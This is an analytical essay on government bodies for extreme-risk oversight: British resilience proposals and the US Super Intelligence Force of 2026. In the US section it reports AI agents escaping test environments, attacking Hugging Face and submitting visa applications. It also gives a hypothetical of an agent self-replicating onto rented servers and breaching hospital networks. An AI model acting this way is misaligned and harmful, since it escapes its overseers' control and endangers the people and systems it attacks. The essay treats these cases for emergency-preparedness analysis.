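For a decade the government had ranked a pandemic among the most serious security risks, but it had planned mainly for influenza. The 2017 register estimated that a new infectious disease of another kind might kill up to 100 people. When the Lords debated the committee's report in January 2023, the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, said Covid-19 had killed about 211,000, according to Hansard (2023), the official record of Parliament. The two-year period does not explain this mistake, because officials had listed the risk but misjudged its size. Outside experts who could challenge the scenario would have helped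 more than a longer horizon.

### The Lords committee's Office for Preparedness and Resilience

The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, set up its committee in October 2020. The committee heard from 85 witnesses, many of whom wanted a body that could challenge the government's assessments and press it to act on them. Peter Ricketts, Cameron's first national security adviser, said there was no point in setting priorities unless somebody systematically checked on progress.

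In December 2021 the committee recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would be a non-departmental body, which normally means the government pays for it but ministers do not run it day to day. The office would set standards of preparedness, audit departments against them and write its own analyses of how well the country could cope. It could commission research, and a standing council of experts would oversee and challenge it. It would also keep a digital library of lessons from past exercises and emergencies, because witnesses had complained that officials often identified lessons but failed to act on them.

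Some witnesses had suggested a minister for resilience. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, argued that this would fail because the minister would lack the rank to make the chancellor and the prime minister spend money on something that was not happening. He wanted an independent body with a legal basis that would report every year on whether the government had followed its advice. The committee accepted his argument against a minister but did not recommend that Parliament create the office by law, so a later government could have closed it easily.

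The chief risk officer could not have given orders to departments, so the office would have relied on publicity and money. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee wanted a spending target for resilience, based on what the office said the country needed, and annual audit reports for Parliament to debate. It also wanted ministers to sign off those reports, which fits badly with independent audit. The recommendation gave no cost for the office.

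The office would not have had a seat on the National Security Council. The committee asked the government to revive the suspended subcommittee so that ministers could discuss risks that crossed departmental boundaries, after officials in the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had brought the departments together. It also wanted the risk assessment to look five years ahead, with an additional 15-year assessment for slow-building, rare and especially serious risks.

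### Three lines of defence

The other proposal had appeared six months earlier in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021), a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Toby Ord is a philosopher who has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, counting the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) set out the staffing and costs behind the report's plan.

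The "three lines of defence", a common arrangement in banks and other companies, separates the people who manage a risk from the people who check on them, and has independent auditors examine both. In government, it could be applied to the risk that a solar storm poses to the electricity grid. Particles from the sun can cause large currents in power lines and damage transformers, which could take weeks or months to repair. The Lords committee reported that Britain would probably have about 12 hours' notice, and would know how badly the storm would hit only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived, so preparations would have to be complete before anyone saw the storm.

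Under Ord's proposal, a two-person unit in the business department, which then covered energy, would be responsible for the risk. The unit would work out what the grid needed, such as spare transformers, and write the plan. The department's minister would still be accountable for it.

The chief risk officer would challenge departments' assumptions. For example, energy officials might assume that hospitals have enough fuel for their generators, while the health department assumes that the power will soon be back. The officer's staff would look for such mismatches and press the departments to correct them. If nobody accepted responsibility for the fuel, the officer could assign it to a minister.

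A National Extreme Risks Institute, outside the government, would audit both the government's plans and the chief risk officer's work. For example, its grid specialist might find that a plan allowed too little time to warn hospitals and that the risk officer's staff had missed this. The institute would answer to Parliament and publish a report alongside every risk assessment and spending review. Ord and his co-authors wanted its experts to have security clearances and the institute to have an endowment, so that ministers could not punish it by cutting its budget.

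| Part of the plan | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight risk units in departments | 24 | £2.08 million |
| Chief risk officer and office | 11 | just under £1 million |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | 13 | £1.02 million |
| Fund for the officer's first projects | none | £4.14 million |

The total was £8.26 million a year, which *Future Proof* compares with a cost of more than £300 billion for Covid-19 in 2020 alone. This comparison makes the proposal look slightly better value than it was, because the money would have paid for analysis, coordination and some small projects, while the protection itself, such as new grid equipment, would have cost much more. *Future Proof* also recommended that the Treasury change the rules that make spending on protection look unattractive. The Treasury's standard discount rate reduces the value of future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year, so £100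 million of damage avoided in 30 years' time counts as about £36 million today.

The plan was less clear about where the officer would sit. Ord wrote that the office should ideally be an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, but also that it should ideally be a non-departmental public body. An office inside the secretariat would be close to the National Security Council and its papers, while a separate body would be more independent of ministers, and it is hard to see how one office could be both. Ord tried to combine these advantages by having the officer report to both the cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and the chair of a new oversight committee. He suggested that the head of the institute could chair the committee, but the head would then be supervising an official whose work the institute was supposed to audit. *Future Proof* also allowed for a member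 of Parliament to chair the committee, which would avoid the problem.

In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk submission to the government, Ord and two colleagues stressed that a different body should run each line of the model. They welcomed officials' efforts to explore it.

### What the government built in 2022

The UK Government replied to the Lords in March 2022. In *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), it supported the principle of stronger accountability and promised "further consideration" of the office and the chief risk officer after two reviews, one of them the public inquiry into Covid-19. It was mainly concerned that a new body might unintentionally weaken the accountability of "those most responsible for managing risk", meaning ministers and their departments.

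The government accepted the recommendation about the National Security Council. It had already set up a subcommittee, National Security Ministers, where the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, would lead discussions of resilience on the prime minister's behalf. It also agreed to look up to five years ahead for some risks, but kept the two-year period for many malicious risks because it thought longer estimates would be too uncertain. It would use a separate method to assess slow-building risks. The Treasury planned to appoint a head of the risk management profession by April 2022, a post concerned with standards and skills.

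Other parts of the government were still discussing the idea. In April 2022, the Government Actuary's Department's blog post *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* noted several recent calls for the role and connected them to a wider question raised by the pandemic, whether the country had given up too much long-term resilience for short-term efficiency.

In September 2022 the Cabinet Office split its emergency staff into the COBR Unit, which took over crisis response, and a new Resilience Directorate, which took over preparation and risk reduction. The COBR Unit is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis. Grenoble later proposed a similar split for the American NSC, where the same people handle planning and emergencies. The UK Government (2023) reported that the separation had brought more stability and capacity for both tasks, but this was the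 Cabinet Office's judgement of its own reorganisation. An assessment by an outside auditor or by the departments would be stronger evidence.

The Resilience Framework followed in December 2022. In extracts that the Covid-19 Inquiry later published, the UK Government (2023) described the directorate's purpose as preventing and reducing sudden and slow-building risks, "rather than only dealing with the consequences of crises". The Framework created a Head of Resilience to guide best practice, a resilience subcommittee of the National Security Council, a training academy and an annual statement to Parliament. Ministers made the first statement in December 2023.

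The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* called this a welcome first step but objected that the government still did not sufficiently separate the people who owned risks from those who oversaw and audited them. The Centre thought the Head of Resilience could become something like a chief risk officer, with real oversight powers, reporting to both the chair of the council's subcommittee (ideally the prime minister) and the chair of an independent institute. This would have linked the post to the council more directly than the 2021 plan. The Centre also thought a five-year horizon was too short for the most extreme risks and asked for 15 to 25 years, perhaps with a separate register.

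When the Lords debated their committee's report in January 2023, the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe, called it "of the highest quality", according to Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). By then the government had chosen to have a Head of Resilience instead of the chief risk officer the committee had recommended.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry and the statutory body

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Her first report, in July 2024, concluded that Britain had not been as prepared for the pandemic as it should have been. In the inquiry's *Chairs statement M1* (2024), she called creating a single, independent statutory body for preparedness the last and most important of her ten recommendations.

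The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* response reproduces the wording of Hallett's recommendation. Under the recommendation, the British government would create the body in consultation with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The body would give all four governments independent, strategic advice on planning for emergencies that affect the whole of society, and it would consult voluntary organisations. Hallett wanted it to start work within a year without waiting for the legislation. It would have been separate from ministers, whereas the American pandemic office, which also has a basis in law, works inside the White House for a president who can leave it empty.

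| | Main power | Place | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords committee's office, 2021 | Sets standards and audits departments | Non-departmental body | No law requested |
| *Future Proof*'s chief risk officer, 2021 | Assigns risks to ministers and checks plans | In the Cabinet Office or beside it | No law requested |
| Head of Resilience, 2022 | Guides best practice | Cabinet Office | Government decision |
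| Inquiry's body, 2024 | Advises the four governments | Independent of all of them | Act of Parliament |

The new Labour government, which had taken office two weeks before the report, had promised a full reply within six months. It replied on 16 January 2025, and ministers repeated the statement in the Lords a week later, according to Hansard (2025). The government "broadly" agreed with the recommendations (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*) but did not commit to the new body.

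Hallett had also wanted the Cabinet Office to take over from lead departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole system, and she was not satisfied on this point. In April she wrote to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster that departments outside the Cabinet Office had limited ability to coordinate the rest of the government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025) also asked for more detail on how the Cabinet Office would monitor preparedness and alert ministers to risks. The education department's lack of a pandemic policy supports her argument, because the health department had no authority over schools and even a very good lead department could not have closed that gap alone.

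In the summer of 2025 the UK Government (2025) published progress reports on each recommendation, including the one on the statutory body. That July it also published a Resilience Action Plan and a Chronic Risks Analysis. The analysis gives a separate public account of slow-building dangers such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which the old two-year assessment had handled badly. This partly met the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's suggestion of a separate register, but the analysis only describes risks. The Action Plan created neither a chief risk officer nor an outside auditor to examine what departments do about them.

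The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, examined ministers' and officials' decisions during the pandemic, and the UK Government has also replied to it. Parliament has meanwhile returned to preparedness through a new National Resilience Committee. One witness, Sian Jones, told members that her work focused on whole-system preparedness because a break in one part affects others. Boor's *Written evidence (NLR0007)* revives the old proposal in a new form, recommending a permanent cabinet-level Office of National Resilience to set standards and verify that government and industry meet them. This is one person's submission, but Boor's complaint that no single body is accountable for cross-sector risks is almost the same as the one the Lords heard in 2021. As of late 2026, Britain does not appear to have appointed a chief risk officer or created the body Hallett proposed.

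### Who should answer for a risk

The government has good reasons for leaving responsibility for risks with departments. Departments employ the specialists, hold the budgets and have the legal powers, so the health department can buy vaccines, which a chief risk officer could not do. Ministers also answer to Parliament for what their departments do. If a risk officer approved a plan that later failed, the minister could blame the officer. This is probably what the government had in mind when it referred to weakening accountability in its 2022 reply.

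The critics mostly agree that departments should manage their own risks, so the main disagreement is about who checks the departments' work. Ord's eight units would have sat largely inside departments. In the last months of Boris Johnson's premiership, the Institute for Government, a think tank, recommended a modified version of the three lines. This version would have left daily management to departments, made each department's top civil servant explicitly responsible for contingency planning, and given a stronger Cabinet Office unit the power to assess plans without being invited.

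The critics have the better argument here. A minister who spends two years in a job has about a 2 per cent chance of facing a once-in-a-century disaster, so failing to prepare for one will almost always go unpunished. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman made the same point to the Lords about whole governments, and added that the public may think it wasteful to prepare for something that never happens. Parliament can question ministers after a disaster, but by then the one who neglected the plan has usually moved on. An auditor could raise the problem while that minister was still in office.

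It is less certain that ministers would act on an auditor's findings. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended the Climate Change Committee as a model because it was set up by law, sits outside the government and reports to Parliament. Yet according to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, the Climate Change Committee had found that Britain's preparations for a warmer climate were not keeping up with the danger, although the government had the resources to do more. Its independence let it criticise the government publicly but did not secure the spending needed.

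A cheaper way to test the idea would be to use the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament and can already investigate how well departments prepare for risks. Ord and colleagues considered extending its remit to cover the third line of defence. They noted that it would lack an institute's expertise in extreme risks. That expertise matters much more for assessing the threat of engineered diseases than for checking whether hospitals have enough fuel for their generators.

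## The Super Intelligence Force and the US government's work on AI risk

The British proposals were for permanent, independent oversight of extreme risks. In October 2026, Donald Trump assigned one such risk, AI, to a temporary task force of senior officials who already had other jobs. The task force, which he named the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report to him. It is not a dedicated office because it is temporary, but its members have more power to act on a finding than any planner on the NSC staff has had.

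### A new official name for AI

Five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers, as far as the law allows, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Statutes still use the old term because a president cannot rewrite them.

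Philosophers and AI researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system that would far outperform the best humans at almost every intellectual task, which nobody has built. In government papers the word now also covers existing AI, such as a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. This does not change how agencies treat the technology, but it is awkward for anyone studying its future. A report on "the risks of SI" could be about fraud this year or about machines that escape human control in the 2030s, so it will have to define the term.

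### The announcement and the reported charter

Trump announced the Force on Sunday 4 October, a few days after meeting the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. He wanted it to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers and religious organisations, and to report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

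Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair. In Trump's first term he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The Force has three vice chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency;
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering;
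- Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce.

Most of what is public about the charter comes from press reports. A Wall Street Journal account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, names several members, including Vice President JD Vance, Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, who are outside the administration's senior ranks, also take part. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's first AI "czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. Rice was national security adviser and then secretary of state under George W. Bush.

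The Force must examine how AI could endanger finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, and whether it could help someone cause an epidemic. It must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards. Its report to Trump must cover these risks as well as civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times.

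Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the 120 days began on 15 October, when the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting. The report would then be due around 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement, it would be due on 1 February. The charter allows the administration to extend the Force's term or hand its functions to an agency.

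The NSC's role is unclear. The published lists of members are incomplete, so Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, may be on the Force or may have sent someone. Three of the named members, Vance, Hegseth and Bessent, belong to the council by law, and any of them could try to put a finding on its agenda. The analysts who wrote *Global Trends* never had such allies. But a report that goes to Trump and Wiles does not have to pass through the deputies and principals, whose staffs normally check for weak evidence before the president sees it.

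### The first two months

At its first meeting, the Force set up three committees, a working group and a study of AI risks. Clayton described most of this to CNBC the next day, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

| Work | Leader | Reported progress by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Study of AI risks | David Sacks | The Force agreed to commission it |
| Reporting of incidents and response | Emil Michael | Members discussed national reporting standards |
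| Critical infrastructure | Scott Kupor | Members discussed legal protection for operators that report attacks |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Andrew Ferguson | The Justice Department formed its own task force |
| Accord with AI companies | Jay Clayton, at first with Sean Cairncross | Companies accepted several deadlines |

Since Clayton replaced Cairncross as acting national cyber director, he has held both posts meant to lead the working group on the accord.

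The president's science advisers will write the risk study. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability", which includes the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to a White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

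Michael's committee is responding to a problem that became public in 2026. That summer an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more such breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened, and sometimes only because independent researchers found them. The Force's leaders warned companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". According to Stan, their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

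On 12 November, task force members discussed national standards for reporting AI-powered cyberattacks and how to get banks, energy companies and other operators to report them without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December, and only Congress can renew it.

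In a memorandum of 13 October, the Justice Department told its task force to organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and to be the main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force may ask prosecutors to notify it before they open an investigation or seek charges, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). It can also advise on legislation, as long as the proposals avoid "burdensome regulation".

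AI executives signed the accord, a voluntary agreement, at the White House in late September. They promised to let outside auditors assess the safety of their systems and to meet regularly to agree on good practice. Trump calls it "morally binding". On 3 December the Force's members met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by the same date (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

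### Powerful readers and a short term

The Force does better than any other American case so far in who receives its work. It reports to the president and the person who controls his schedule. Andrew Marshall wrote for one cabinet secretary, and the pandemic office's only official in the summer of 2026 was on loan from a department. Several of the Force's members would also carry out its recommendations, so they are unlikely to be surprised by them.

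Its legal basis is much weaker. Trump created it by announcement and can end it the same way. It also has no single home in government, because its four leaders still run or help run four different agencies. After the cuts to the NSC's staff, borrowing senior officials from elsewhere was probably the fastest way to start. But nobody on the published list of leaders works only on AI risk, and it is unclear how many staff support them.

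The reported charter lists many subjects but states no time horizon. The Office of Net Assessment usually looks twenty or thirty years ahead, which may be far too long for AI. According to a Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, some researchers say that people building the technology believe it could kill humans within ten years. An analyst who took that seriously would have to study systems that do not yet exist, and do so soon. Most of the Force's public work has dealt with past incidents and promises due within weeks. Any longer-term analysis is most likely to appear in the section on model control in the science advisers' study.

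The Force has little protection for unwelcome findings. The president chose all four of its leaders, and they support his policy in public. Sacks advised Trump on AI at the start of the term, so his study will have to assess dangers that grew partly under policies he helped make. He is also an investor. Other members of his council may disagree with him, and publishing the full study with any dissents would let outsiders judge how freely they wrote.

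Clayton is in a more awkward position because he has argued publicly that falling behind in AI would be dangerous, and he also supervises the analysts who assess how far ahead or behind other countries are. If they concluded that China was well behind, or that the race itself was making accidents more likely, that would weaken their director's case. His office abolished its long-range unit, the Strategic Futures Group, in 2025, so he has no standing team to assess how AI might change the balance of power by 2040.

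### What Clayton and Kupor argue

"The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told The Wall Street Journal. He argued that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, and that the country could manage them better if it led. He expects rules to develop through dialogue with companies, and points to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve handle risk. Officials said industry would remain the main vehicle for managing the dangers.

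Kupor made a related case on CNBC on 12 October. He said that developers must test their products before release and tell the government when something goes wrong, and that existing product liability laws already make them responsible for harm. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check the results and enforce the law. He rejected a general slowdown because other countries would carry on. "There is no magical kill switch," he said, according to MeriTalk.

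Kupor is right that a slowdown by the United States alone would not stop China. Clayton's argument is also reasonable where the danger is a hostile government using AI to attack American networks, because a country with better systems can probably defend itself better. His argument is much weaker for accidents, because a system that its developers cannot control is dangerous whoever builds it, and a company racing to release a model first has less time to test it.

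The comparison with financial regulation also partly undermines his argument. The SEC and the Federal Reserve do talk constantly with the firms they supervise, but they also have legal power over them. Listed companies must publish audited accounts, and large banks must admit government examiners and hold enough capital to absorb losses. If the Force followed that model closely, it would recommend compulsory audits of AI companies and give officials the right to inspect them.

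The arrangement has other merits that do not depend on the race with China. The Force moves quickly. Within two months of its creation, it got companies to agree to commitments with set dates, whereas the assessment of global catastrophic risks that Congress ordered in 2022 arrived ten months late. The Force's members can also commit their own agencies during a meeting, which the heads of planning offices on Bush's committee could seldom do.

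### Two objections from Congress

Hindustan Times reported objections to the Force from two Democratic members of Congress. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey asked whether it would produce concrete protections or turn out to be a public relations exercise.

Trahan is right about durability, since the Force's term is 120 days. A law alone would not be enough, as the empty pandemic office showed. But Congress can give a body things a president cannot, such as its own budget and the power to fine a company that hides a breach. Those would matter more here than permanence, because AI companies hold most of the information about what their systems have done, and the government has often learned of incidents late.

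Gottheimer's question will become easier to answer because the companies have accepted deadlines. By early February, anyone will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor and whether its board has met to review the results. However, the reported commitments do not include publishing the auditors' findings, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

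Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC can already act against companies that deceive consumers, and in principle it might bring such a case against a company that publicly promised an audit and never carried one out, though much would depend on the exact wording of the promise. Ferguson would also have to decide whether to pursue companies he is working with on the Force.

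### The agencies that could check

Kupor said the government was not "just going to sit around" and wait for companies to vouch for their own work. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, already evaluates new models on a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

The centre is poorly prepared for that role. It hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It has also stopped publishing its research. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quoted two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices, which the article does not identify. Critics fear officials there could soften the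 centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money.

Both could happen. A testing centre has little influence if nobody in the White House reads its work, but its results are useful only if they don't depend on whether the White House likes them. An easy safeguard would be to resume publishing the test results before the White House has a chance to comment on them, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

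The Force has also had little visible contact with another obvious partner, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps the companies that run power grids, pipelines and water systems defend their networks. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, noted that CISA was absent from public discussions of the Force, and experts told him that the Force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result. CISA may be involved through its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, which the Force is supposed to consult. But Kupor, whose own agency handles federal personnel, oversees the committee on infrastructure.

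CISA had nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November than when Trump took office. The White House has since lifted hiring limits on the agency, according to MeriTalk. It said it had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. If those recruits arrive, the agency could take on some of the Force's infrastructure work when the Force's term ends.

### The State Department's longer view

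The State Department also covers some of these subjects through its Bureau of Emerging Threats, announced in March 2026. The bureau deals with dangers in cyberspace and space and with the misuse of new technologies, including AI. It has an office for threat assessment, and its brief covers the decades ahead. This makes it closer than the Force to a dedicated office for long-term security analysis, although it also handles policy and diplomacy.

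The bureau has an unusual advantage in reaching the NSC because Rubio both heads the department and sets the council's agenda. While he holds both jobs, the threat assessment office has to persuade only one person to get a finding onto that agenda. Future secretaries of state will probably have to argue for agenda time, as other officials do.

Like any office in a department, the bureau could be merged with another by a later secretary, as Bolton merged the health security directorate at the NSC. Diplomats also have little authority over AI companies in California, so the bureau is better suited to questions such as how a rival might use AI against American allies in the 2030s, or which limits other governments might accept. The Force, whose leaders include the FTC chair and the Pentagon's head of technology, has more influence over American companies but no comparable instruction to look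 decades ahead. It is unclear whether the two bodies share their work.

### Planning for an AI emergency

Wasil and colleagues' 2024 paper proposed a unit modelled partly on the pandemic office. It also examined how well the federal government could handle three situations. In the first, a powerful AI system escapes human control. In the second, a foreign government steals the weights of such a system, the numbers that contain what it has learned, and can then run its own copy. In the third, someone bypasses the safeguards of a publicly available model and uses it to develop a biological weapon.

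These correspond closely to the three subjects that the Force chose for its risk study two years later. When the paper was written, loss of control was mostly a prediction, but the breakouts of 2026 gave officials real, though much milder, examples to learn from. Its method is still useful. For each situation, the researchers asked whether the government could detect, prevent and respond to the problem, which made a gap at any stage easy to see.

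A hypothetical case shows how far the Force's work would go toward meeting that test. Suppose that late on a Saturday an AI agent at an American company copies itself to rented computers in three countries and starts breaking into hospital networks to get more computing power. Under the system Michael is designing, the company would alert the government quickly, which is an improvement on 2026. Someone would still have to decide whether to order the company to shut down its service, who should ask the foreign governments to switch off the rented machines, and who should warn the hospitals. CISA would be the natural choice to warn the hospitals, and the State Department to contact the foreign governments. If officials have to work out these roles on Saturday night, the agent will have several more hours to spread.

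The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also argued for preparing for AI emergencies in a November 2025 report. It presented preparation as a way to keep America's lead in AI, which should make the idea easier for this administration to accept. A serious accident could turn voters against the technology and lead to the kind of regulation Trump wants to avoid. Preparation also costs little compared with slowing down development, because it mostly consists of writing and rehearsing plans.

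Neither proposal requires the government to settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. Next year, FEMA could run an exercise based on the hospital example with the companies that signed the accord. The Force could recommend such an exercise in its February report. Because its charter allows it to pass its functions to an agency, it could also name the agency that would have to act on the results.

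## The arguments for and against a dedicated office

The members of the Super Intelligence Force can act on what they find, but its leaders all have other jobs. The staff of a dedicated office have time to study distant problems but usually depend on someone else to address them. The philosophers John and MacAskill, who explained why governments neglect the future, have also made a general case for such offices. Critics have disputed that case on several grounds.

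### Research institutes inside government

In a chapter of Cargill and John's *The Long View* (2021), a collection on policy and philanthropy, John and MacAskill argue that national governments should set up many new research institutes of their own. In regular published reports, the institutes would record long-term trends, summarise research in a form legislators can use, estimate the effects of policies, and point out important problems that fall outside the political cycle.

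Suppose a government plans to build thousands of cheap homes on a coast where the sea is rising, and an institute publishes a report estimating the flood damage over the next 60 years. A minister who had not known about the danger could change the plan, while one who knew and did not care would have to defend it to opponents and voters who had read the report.

As safeguards, the essay proposes that the institutes be independent of existing government offices and choose their own research subjects. Professional associations could select the researchers, which would keep politicians out of hiring. A very broad mandate would let an institute change subjects as circumstances changed over the decades. The essay also suggests that legislators might be required to read and respond to the reports.

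The main American precedent in the essay is the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. According to a 1990 study by the Carnegie Commission on Science, Technology, and Government, 91 per cent of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. According to another analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion in the 1980s. The office probably deserves only part of the credit for those savings, because oil prices fell sharply in that decade, which gave Congress another good reason to stop subsidising substitutes.

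The US Office of Technology Assessment was less independent than the institutes John and MacAskill want. A board of senators and representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw its work. The board probably helped the office study questions that Congress cared about, but it did not prevent a new Republican majority from ending the office's funding in 1995.

John and MacAskill's argument applies only partly to an office alongside a national security council. They expect published reports to embarrass politicians who ignore them, but most papers for a council are secret. Unless the office also published a version of its findings, it would have to persuade its readers without public pressure.

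### Capture and incentives

In July 2020, the physicist Jess Riedel criticised an earlier version of the essay as naive about public choice, the field of economics that treats politicians, officials and lobbyists as people who pursue their own interests. Riedel expected groups with short-term goals to try to capture the institutes, and asked how the plan would stop them. A defence contractor, for example, might offer well-paid jobs to an institute's senior staff, who would then be reluctant to call the contractor's aircraft obsolete. Riedel also asked why governments should do this research themselves when they could pay universities to do it.

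John replied that most governments already have more expertise than they can absorb and do not know whom to trust. He said they need a few reliable, non-partisan groups that work closely with officials and condense existing research into short reports. He did not object to a university or private institute doing this, but found it hard to see how one could. He thought an official body would also have more public standing, so ignoring it would hurt a government more. To prevent capture, he suggested letting professional associations or a lottery choose the researchers, and replacing the leaders often.

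The first part of this answer is persuasive, and it changes what kind of office a government should want. The essay argues that officials lack good information about the future, while John replies that they have too much information. Both can be true, but an office that condenses research needs forecasters less than it needs clear writers whom officials trust.

The protections against capture are weaker. Professional associations have their own interests, so an association of nuclear engineers is unlikely to choose many sceptics of nuclear power. Replacing leaders often would make them harder to influence, but the office would lose the kind of experience Andrew Marshall gained in four decades at the Pentagon. The American offices also suffered more from the administrations they served than from lobbyists, and choosing researchers by lottery would not have stopped Pete Hegseth or Tulsi Gabbard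 from closing an office.

Riedel also questioned the essay's proposal for a permanent citizens' assembly to speak for future generations, asking what, without enforcement or feedback, would make its members act for people not yet born. John admitted that the assembly had no strong mechanism for this and relied on the concern for the future that nearly everyone already has.

Analysts in a dedicated office have the same problem. Someone who writes in 2026 about the world of 2051 may well retire before anyone can judge the work, and until then has reasons to please current readers or exaggerate the dangers they study. For a proposed legislative chamber, John and MacAskill suggest pensions that depend on results several decades later. That would be hard to apply to an analyst, because nobody could say how much one paper had contributed to 25 years without a war. A simpler remedy is to have the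 staff also make dated predictions about the next few years, and to check how accurate they were.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Even with good staff and sound incentives, an office would be useless if nobody could forecast far enough ahead. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of oil in a critique that readers discuss in *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*. In the 1970s, Patel wrote, the relevant experts commonly believed that world oil production would peak by the 1990s, because they could not anticipate the technologies that later opened up new reserves. He argued that a long-term research institute would have told the government to stock up on foreign oil, leaving the poorest people unable to afford heating and transport.

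One failed forecast does not show how often such forecasts fail. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for better evidence in past forecasts and reported in *How feasible is long range forecasting* that it was hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, the data needed to check others had disappeared or never existed, and forecasters rarely gave probabilities.

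Researchers who have managed to score long-range forecasts got very different results. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The sources included a think tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated each prediction from 0 to 1 by whether the technology existed in working form anywhere in the world, and the average was 0.76. Predictions about sensors scored 0.95, while those about weapons fired at visible targets scored 0.50.

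An earlier study, which Kott and Perconti cite, found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Much of the difference from their own result probably comes from the scoring rules. The earlier study counted a 20-year forecast as successful only if the technology arrived within six years of the predicted date, whereas Kott and Perconti asked only whether it existed by 2020. They also excluded predictions that were too vague to score, including Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of the coming revolution in warfare, which they called "insightful and prescient" but which gave no time horizon.

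Kott and Perconti, who both held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, concluded that such forecasts can guide research spending. They did not count important technologies that nobody had predicted, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation. This makes their conclusion less reassuring for a security council, which worries more about a weapon it never expected than about a predicted weapon that fails to arrive.

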